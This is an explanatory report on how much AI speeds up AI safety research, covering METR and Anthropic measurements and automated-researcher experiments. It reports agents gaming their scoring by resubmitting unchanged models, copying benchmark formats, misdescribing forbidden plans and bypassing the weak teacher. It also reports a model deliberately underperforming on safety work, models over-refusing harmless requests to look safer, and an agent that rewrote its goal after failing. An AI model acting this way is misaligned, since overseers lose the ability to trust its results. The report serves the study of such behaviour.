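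The AI judge probably also overestimated the time needed without AI. Deng compared its estimates with 34 human ones and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, but most were longer. The judge's estimates assumed a generic engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When Deng asked several staff to estimate their own savings over a few days, every answer was below the transcript figure.

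Her method has another weakness for research, where reading results is a large part of the work. If a researcher spends twenty minutes reading an agent's results without typing, those minutes do not count as working time, which makes the time savings look larger.

The person with the highest figure ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may increase the savings, but Deng could not establish that it did, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable. Epoch AI has also used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken by hand. It too calls the result an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

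### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value. The value questions were how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI.

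The median speed uplift was 3, while the medians for value uplift ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher than value uplift, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. On one value question, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 a year earlier and 2 at the time of the survey, and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

These estimates are respondents' beliefs, and the sample probably isn't representative. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported a value uplift of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the work was faster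 or more plentiful rather than ten times more valuable.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group it examined, and METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know how badly developers misjudged themselves in the first trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to lower their estimates too far. Their tasks may also differ from those of other respondents, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff are better calibrated.

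If METR's staff reported lower value uplift because they estimate it more accurately, everyone else's uplift is probably lower than reported. If they reported less because their tasks differ, safety researchers may actually gain less than other technical workers, perhaps because they spend more of their time judging ambiguous results. METR cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right, because it has no independent measure of what respondents produced.

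### What AI companies count

Companies can observe their own staff more closely than outsiders can, but their most widely quoted figures don't measure research output. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is a share of lines of code, so it doesn't show how much time anyone saved. It also excludes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase, which may make up much of a safety experiment.

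In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a later report, Anthropic economists and outside academics said that code commits per engineer had risen about fivefold in six months. They also noted that more code does not necessarily mean better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

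Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. It also reports that the share of interactive sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. So even if agents work many more hours than their users, the users' research may not advance at the same rate.

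Anthropic employees reported in one survey that they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive. In a later survey of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI was available. METR suspects that people answering such questions think about the tasks they do now, which would raise the figure. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

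METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and pointed out that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much of each task Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" corresponds to level 4, where a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or above, but none is at level 5, full autonomy.

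Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July 2026, which it grouped into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Even if the ratings are right, they describe how people and AI divide the work rather than how fast it gets done. A task can move from level 3 to level 4 and take just as long if the person now spends the time checking.

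OpenAI's *Research acceleration* counts the tasks its agents completed, but people had to intervene in some of them. An agent that a researcher has to correct twice saves less time than one that finishes the same task alone. To estimate how much faster researchers worked, OpenAI would also need to know how much time they spent intervening and how long the tasks would have taken without the agent.

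### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for the output of an Anthropic researcher. He starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Here *Y* is the value of the research, *C* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of everything else the researcher does, such as thinking and writing, and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If the amount of code increases eightfold and the rest stays the same, the value of the research is multiplied by 8^β. Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so the factor is √8, or about 2.8.

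His assumptions also show how much the three kinds of uplift can differ. The researcher still spends half her time coding. Without AI, her new workload would take 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 times as long, so her speed uplift is 4.5. Her old workload now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56 per cent as long as it did, so her uplift on old tasks is 1.8, as Amdahl's law implies. Her value uplift is 2.8. She could truthfully report any of these numbers, depending on how she understood the question.

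The Cobb-Douglas model fixes how easily code can replace other work, and Kwa also tested other assumptions. If the two replace each other poorly, extra code is soon of little use, so researchers spend less time coding. To have produced eight times as much code, they must then have written it more than 20 times faster. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and writing code about four times faster is enough. The uplift is 2.75 in one case where replacement is poor and 3.07 in one where it is easy. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

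The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's first trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, which is Kwa's uncertain central figure, the increase in code after adjusting for length is 4.4 times and the researcher's uplift is about 2. Kwa left out AI help with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. His best guess is about 2.5.

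Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no person other than Kwa has. He also infers the value of code from the time researchers spend on it, which assumes they divide their time sensibly. That assumption may not hold for developers who thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and Kwa acknowledges that people may write more code because it has become more fun.

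### Whether AI research has doubled its pace

An organisation's overall pace depends on computing power as well as on its researchers' uplift. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that its progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", and that the gains were mostly in engineering and not in research judgement. Kwa thinks this is compatible with his estimate. He cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research and development grows as labour uplift to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a labour uplift of 2.8 multiplies the overall pace by only 1.8. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic has not published the method behind its statement, so outsiders cannot check whether this formula explains the difference between that statement and Kwa's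 estimate.

METR has since produced a higher estimate. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and saw results from unreleased models as well as data on training and computing power. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, they were improving 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

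METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though with considerable uncertainty. If 80 per cent of the additional 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. This is less than a doubling, so the new estimate does not clearly contradict the statement from April, which also concerned an earlier period. METR's figure is also higher than the one Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5. In an explainer, Globaia says this is mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

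Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic could censor confidential information, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence for its conclusions. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

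The assessment also shows that employees can report much larger speedups than their organisation achieves. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They may have been right about particular tasks, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, and METR found that researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant.

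### The missing measure of safety output

An acceleration in model capabilities at Anthropic shows how quickly the systems that safety researchers study are changing, but not how much faster those researchers are learning to control them. Anthropic's poll covered research teams across the company, and its published median does not separate safety staff from the rest. METR's transcripts and staff survey come closer to measuring the speed of safety work, but the transcripts cover seven people for a month and the survey answers are impressions.

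Anthropic has published one figure specifically about safety work. In a sample week in July 2026, safety accounted for about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research and development. This suggests that safety work at Anthropic uses AI-driven research more heavily, relative to its size, than other work there. However, computing power is an input to research and a poor measure of how much work is done. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model.

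None of these studies tracks the output of safety research over time. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at whether public records showed discoveries speeding up in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, according to METR's *Notes*. Progress in those fields is easier to track because a software vulnerability either exists or doesn't, and other people can check a proof or time an algorithm.

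A count of safety papers or evaluations, though simple to compile, would have the same fault as a count of lines of code. Agents make papers, evaluations and code faster to produce, so the counts could rise steeply while researchers learned little more about whether models are safe. A measure of value would have to include, for example, how many findings other groups reproduced or how many changed the way a developer trained or released a model. This evidence often takes months or years to appear, and by then the researchers will be using different tools.

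The comparison of effort is still incomplete. METR's assessment was also supposed to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

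## Agents that run the whole loop against a measurable target

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are uncertain partly because a person and an agent share the work and nobody scores the result. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 avoided both problems. People did most of their work beforehand, when they chose safety problems where success could be measured with a number and decided how to score them. They then left automated researchers to work on the problems for days at a time.

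### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to become much better than the weak model that taught it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports what happened when nine automated researchers, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked on this problem.

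The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the student had four billion. In the main task, a model compares two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here *weak* is the teacher's score on a separate test, *student* is the student's score after training on the teacher's labels, and *ceiling* is its score after training on correct labels. Suppose *weak* is 60 per cent and *ceiling* is 80 per cent. A student that copies all the teacher's mistakes also scores 60 per cent, so its PGR is 0. A student that scores 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5.

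Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, those scores would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent correct. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent worked in an isolated environment. It could read the other agents' findings on a shared forum, copy their code and send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues did not tell the agents which steps to follow. In earlier trials, agents with a fixed workflow had rushed into full training runs, whereas agents without one first tested their assumptions with small experiments.

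Starting each agent in a different direction helped, even when the direction was as vague as "use interpretability tools" or "reweight the training data". Agents without such directions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these undirected agents still reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and reached 0.68. Another kept only examples whose labels matched the way the student already grouped similar texts, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues called the second method alien, although they could still understand it. They also said checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

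The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates how much better the agents were at research. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, roughly a seventh of the agents' time. They also only tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and used the test scores to guide their search, so the test set was no longer held out. Some agents also tried to game the scoring. For example, in a side task on mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic said it had detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

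### Outside the original test

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot replies and applied them to two new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging code. They adjusted the settings but left the methods unchanged. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

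The researchers next applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products. The best configuration improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method described in the technical report had scored 0.78 in the original setting, well below the best.

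Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading off which reply the model preferred. They tested a single idea, so the failure does not show that the agents' methods can't work on production models. Still, the failure fits the results on code. The agents were good at finding exploitable features of particular models and datasets, and a method stopped working when those features were absent.

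### The August loop, step by step

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers ten more familiar problems (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). All ten already had public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that automated research is riskier when evaluating it depends on flawed human judgement.

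For each failure, they chose a small open model with plenty of room for improvement. The deception experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The agents had to stop it from stating things it knew to be false when a user pressured it, so the task closely resembles the example of the small model that lies.

People read about 25 questions and 25 model replies from each candidate benchmark to check that the answer key was correct and that the questions brought out the intended behaviour. Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on, and another that the agents never saw.

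The run started with a literature survey. Four agents searched the web, read papers and wrote up each method in a shared document as a recipe with its training formula and settings. Five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the same failure in parallel, each repeating the following steps.

1. **Proposal.** The agent started a fresh session and read a file recording what it had already tried. It consulted the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, ranked a few possible methods and picked one.
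2. **Mini-paper.** It then wrote a short paper explaining why the method should work, how it would train the model and what data it would use, with at least five references. The system froze this text before training and later published it unchanged alongside the result, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome.
3. **Code check.** One AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, or training data generated by Claude or by any model larger than the one being trained. This stopped agents from simply teaching the small model to imitate Claude. Another monitor compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected material differences like those that *Beyond the Text* found. An agent that edited its code afterwards needed new approval.
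4. **Training.** The program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a processor made for AI work.
5. **Scoring.** A separate evaluator ran the benchmarks on the trained model and returned only summary scores. The hidden benchmark was stored under a different user account that the agents could not read.
6. **Sharing.** The result and the code went onto a forum and a leaderboard, where the other agents could build on them.

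The agents continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. In the sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues removed parts of this system to see how the scores changed. Without the forum and leaderboard, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. However, they compared single runs of each version, and repeat runs of the same version varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure.

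### How the score works

For each benchmark *b*, the evaluator calculated what share of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. If training raises the share of honest answers from 60 to 80 per cent, the fraction of the gap closed is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A fraction of 0 means no improvement, and a negative fraction means training made the model worse.

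The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.5 on another and 0.2 on a third, the product is 0.08 and the geometric mean is its cube root, about 0.43. The ordinary average is 0.50. If any fraction is 0, the score is 0, however well the method does on the other benchmarks. The evaluator also sets the score to 0 if any fraction is negative.

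This gives agents a reason to work on the weakest benchmark. Raising the lowest fraction from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the score from 0.43 to 0.54, but raising the highest from 0.8 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.46. With an ordinary average, both changes would raise the score by the same amount.

A method also had to pass a capability check covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The evaluator rejected a method if the confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the intervals were wide, and a model could lose up to about 11 to 13 points on a test and still pass.

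The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic overstated the result when it wrote in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The check could rule out a collapse in capabilities but not show that the models were as capable as before.

### Results on ten failures

The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. In simulated conversations run with Petri, the trained models also behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length.

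The Petri result is stronger evidence than the hidden benchmark results, because Chen and colleagues used the benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further but selected nothing on the basis of Petri. But both tests looked for the same kind of failure that the agents had been working on. For deception, that meant lying under pressure, not lying when asked to. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a model that became more honest in this way would also deceive less in other ways.

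On deception, the best method in the main run closed 82 per cent of the gap. The agent recorded what Gemma answered to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer under pressure. The agent also wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. Gemma learned to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one, so it did not learn to contradict everything a user said.

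Agents working on the same failure mostly converged on one technique from the literature and refined it. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To test what mattered most for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the agents' choices. Agents that could build any training data but could only train the model to imitate it closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Agents that could also penalise the model for moving too far from a fixed copy of itself closed 18.7 per cent, and agents with no such limits closed 26.4 per cent.

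Long searches may be less valuable than the benchmark scores suggest. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different places on the leaderboard. On a scale where lower is better, the untrained Gemma scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7, a difference that could be chance. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Improvements beyond the middle of the leaderboard had little visible effect on behaviour in conversation, though four methods per failure are too few to prove that the gains had stopped.

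After the runs, another AI monitor read the agents' work and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as attempts to cheat. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In the others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or misdescribed a forbidden plan. None of these methods became a reported result. The 2.4 per cent includes only the attempts the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

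### A nearly equal model trains its successor

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers may eventually want today's model to train a more capable successor. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of Claude Opus 4.8 saved partway through training. This version had received some training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

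Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. It could only create training data, not new training methods, and the evaluator rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. The best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet's solution used about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

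That comparison rests on a Petri audit of only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's production training has to deal with many other behaviours. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. The two models are also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the trial provides little evidence about how well a model could train a far more capable successor.

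### Why the 28 researchers are not a fair comparison

Chen and colleagues also commissioned 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, which covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could use AI to find papers and write up their proposals, but the idea itself had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

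The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. They took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it, so their early attempts were usually no better than the best idea a person had submitted without seeing any results.

The researchers could not improve their ideas after a test, whereas an agent that scored 0 because one benchmark had not changed could see which one and fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above 0. The agents' figure was also somewhat inflated because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

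On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas closed 20 per cent. These figures compare the winners of long searches with the average of six untested proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20 per cent. That proposal used the same core method as the agents' winner, which was to train Gemma to stick to its own honest answers under pressure.

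Agents have less of an advantage over finished human work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares the work of 11 agents with existing human-built versions on six parts of building an AI system. On each of five parts, at least one agent beat the human version. On the sixth, post-training, which is the stage Chen and colleagues' agents worked on, the three best agents roughly matched the human version. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve on published methods for 20 scientific benchmarks. The best agent improved held-out results by an average of 10.4 per cent, largely because of a few unusually big gains.

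Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour rather than treating their comparison as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. Cost is one argument for this arrangement. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on one idea cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they used for training.

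### Why human starting ideas did not help

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the human ideas were useful as starting points. They compared 30 runs that each began from one human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in the first group had to implement the idea faithfully before changing it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

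In another test on jailbreaks, some teams gave each of their five agents a different human idea. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents converged on the same family of techniques. Teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

This seems to contradict the April study, in which different starting directions helped a lot. The literature survey may explain the difference. In August, all the agents began with the same collection of published methods for the failure in question, and the new human ideas often resembled those methods. The experiment therefore shows that one more proposal added little when the agents had already read the published methods, not that agents can do without human ideas. Weak-to-strong supervision is also a less settled problem, with no obvious technique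 for all the agents to converge on.

### What the loop needs

The most important requirement is a score that people can trust, because the agents will find whatever raises it. Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The easiest way for a model to look safer was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so the evaluator rejected models that refused too often. The best accepted 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6. The best rejected one scored 48.0 and would have ranked above it without that rule, even though it was safer mainly because it was less useful.

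Scoring several benchmarks together also made it harder for a narrow trick to score well. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap there but only 2 per cent on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with jailbreaks. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark and made progress on it, but the average change when the winning methods were tested on the other benchmarks was close to zero.

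The trials also have to use little time and compute. Because each method took half an hour to train, agents could test about 150 methods per failure, most of which did not work or added little. Runs on the larger models took much more compute. Each occupied 12 agents for a week, with eight processors per agent, or about 16,000 processor-hours if they ran continuously. Failures that appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days would slow the loop further. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

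Finally, the loop needs a held-out test. Wen and colleagues learned how far their agents' methods generalised only when they tested them on mathematics and code and with Sonnet 4. In August, the hidden benchmarks and Petri served as the held-out tests. Such a test loses its value if researchers repeatedly use it to choose between methods.

### Turning more safety problems into scores

Others are trying to put more safety research into this form. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed a single large benchmark of safety research tasks. The tasks would be what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" problems, where anyone can check progress by looking at a number. Examples include auditing games, in which researchers try to find a flaw that someone deliberately trained into a model, and making a model resist jailbreaks.

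Benchmarks for parts of safety research already exist, such as AuditBench for auditing and SAEScientist-Bench. frmsaul argues that a broad, popular benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can safely delegate and to which models, and that it would encourage AI companies to compete over safety research as they do over capabilities. It might also reveal when a model deliberately performs badly on safety work, which frmsaul says OpenAI has reported in GPT-6 Astra. A low score alone would not prove that a model did this on purpose, because a model that is bad at the task would get the same score.

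A small experiment from November 2026 shows how quickly someone can set up this type of loop. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed most of the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to make the model safe again while keeping it useful. The name "blue-teaming" comes from cybersecurity, where the blue team defends a system. GPT-6.1 Sol had one processor and 12 hours, during which it wrote example conversations, trained the model on them and studied the results.

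The agent could test each attempt on 338 questions as often as it liked, while the other 337 were reserved for the version it finally chose. An AI judge graded every reply three times. On the reserved questions, the judge found harmful assistance in 470 of 663 gradings before the repair and in one afterwards, compared with 26 for Google's official version. The combined score rose from 45.5 to 93.3, above the official version's 79.5.

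The repaired model also refused harmless requests more often, in 25 of 348 gradings (about 7 per cent), compared with none before the repair and 2 per cent for the official version. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on this increase. The chosen version met the limit on the questions used during the search but exceeded it on the hidden final questions. Both sets came from the same two public benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of requests.

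Chen and colleagues suggest ways for agents to work on less convenient problems. An AI system could turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a full evaluation, which would quickly give agents a measurable target. For failures that appear only in long and expensive runs, a model could predict which methods are likely to work, so that agents test only those. Another model could predict which new failures to test for, based on how an AI system was trained and how earlier versions failed. Each of these tools would need its own checks, since an error in a prediction or a generated test would mislead every agent that relied on it.

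frmsaul expects some problems to resist this treatment, including some forms of robustness to deliberate attacks and the question of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Even for the problems that do fit, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

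## Research questions that have no score to improve

Many questions in safety research have no score that measures progress toward an answer. For example, if a small model lies less after training on honest conversations, an agent can search for training changes that reduce the lying further, but a researcher may want to know why the training worked.

To find out, she first needs possible explanations. The model may have become more confident about facts it knows, or it may have learned to recognise factual quizzes. She has to decide what evidence would distinguish these explanations, such as a test that hides the same facts in ordinary conversation, and how large a difference would convince her. If the results are unclear, she has to judge whether the test was too small or the explanation was wrong, and at some point whether to give up. The agents in Anthropic's August study learned within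 about half an hour whether a method had raised the score, but a poor choice in her project may go unnoticed until an expert reads the finished paper.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions of this kind with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives only the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, so it cannot find the paper's answer online. It investigates the question and writes its own paper. The people who wrote the original, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

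The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, with authors at the UK AI Security Institute, was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This matters for safety because a model's persona affects how readily it cheats or takes unauthorised actions.

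The other paper, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data without retraining. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the right answers for the new cases and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

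Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, software that lets models from different companies work as agents. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, processors for experiments and free access to the web. It could start helper agents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee, and it could consult three outside AI reviewing tools. People stepped in three times, to repair a software fault, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask the agents to make their papers easier to read.

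The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre". Nguyen objected most to the reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

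The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions, and most expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

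Both reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Africa found it significant that the agent's model in the personas paper picked up the style of harmful answers without the harmful content. Other researchers have shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. However, Africa suspected that the model didn't produce the harmful behaviour largely because the agent's training sets were small.

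### What went wrong in the logs

The agents had little sense of what a publishable result requires. The personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so a high count does not show any deeper change in its behaviour. When the agent tried ten traits instead of five, its results no longer held.

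The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The TabPFN agent took its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and every round ended in a weak reject. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen made later, but they mixed these with minor ones, and the agents treated all the objections as about equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to run a better experiment. One AI reviewer complained that the personas paper contained a 40-line passage that "argues with hypothetical reviewers".

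Neither agent went back and started again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. A human researcher with that much time would probably have tried something else first, but the agent changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had failed to build was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing.

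The agents also managed their time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. The team suspects that agents don't know how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

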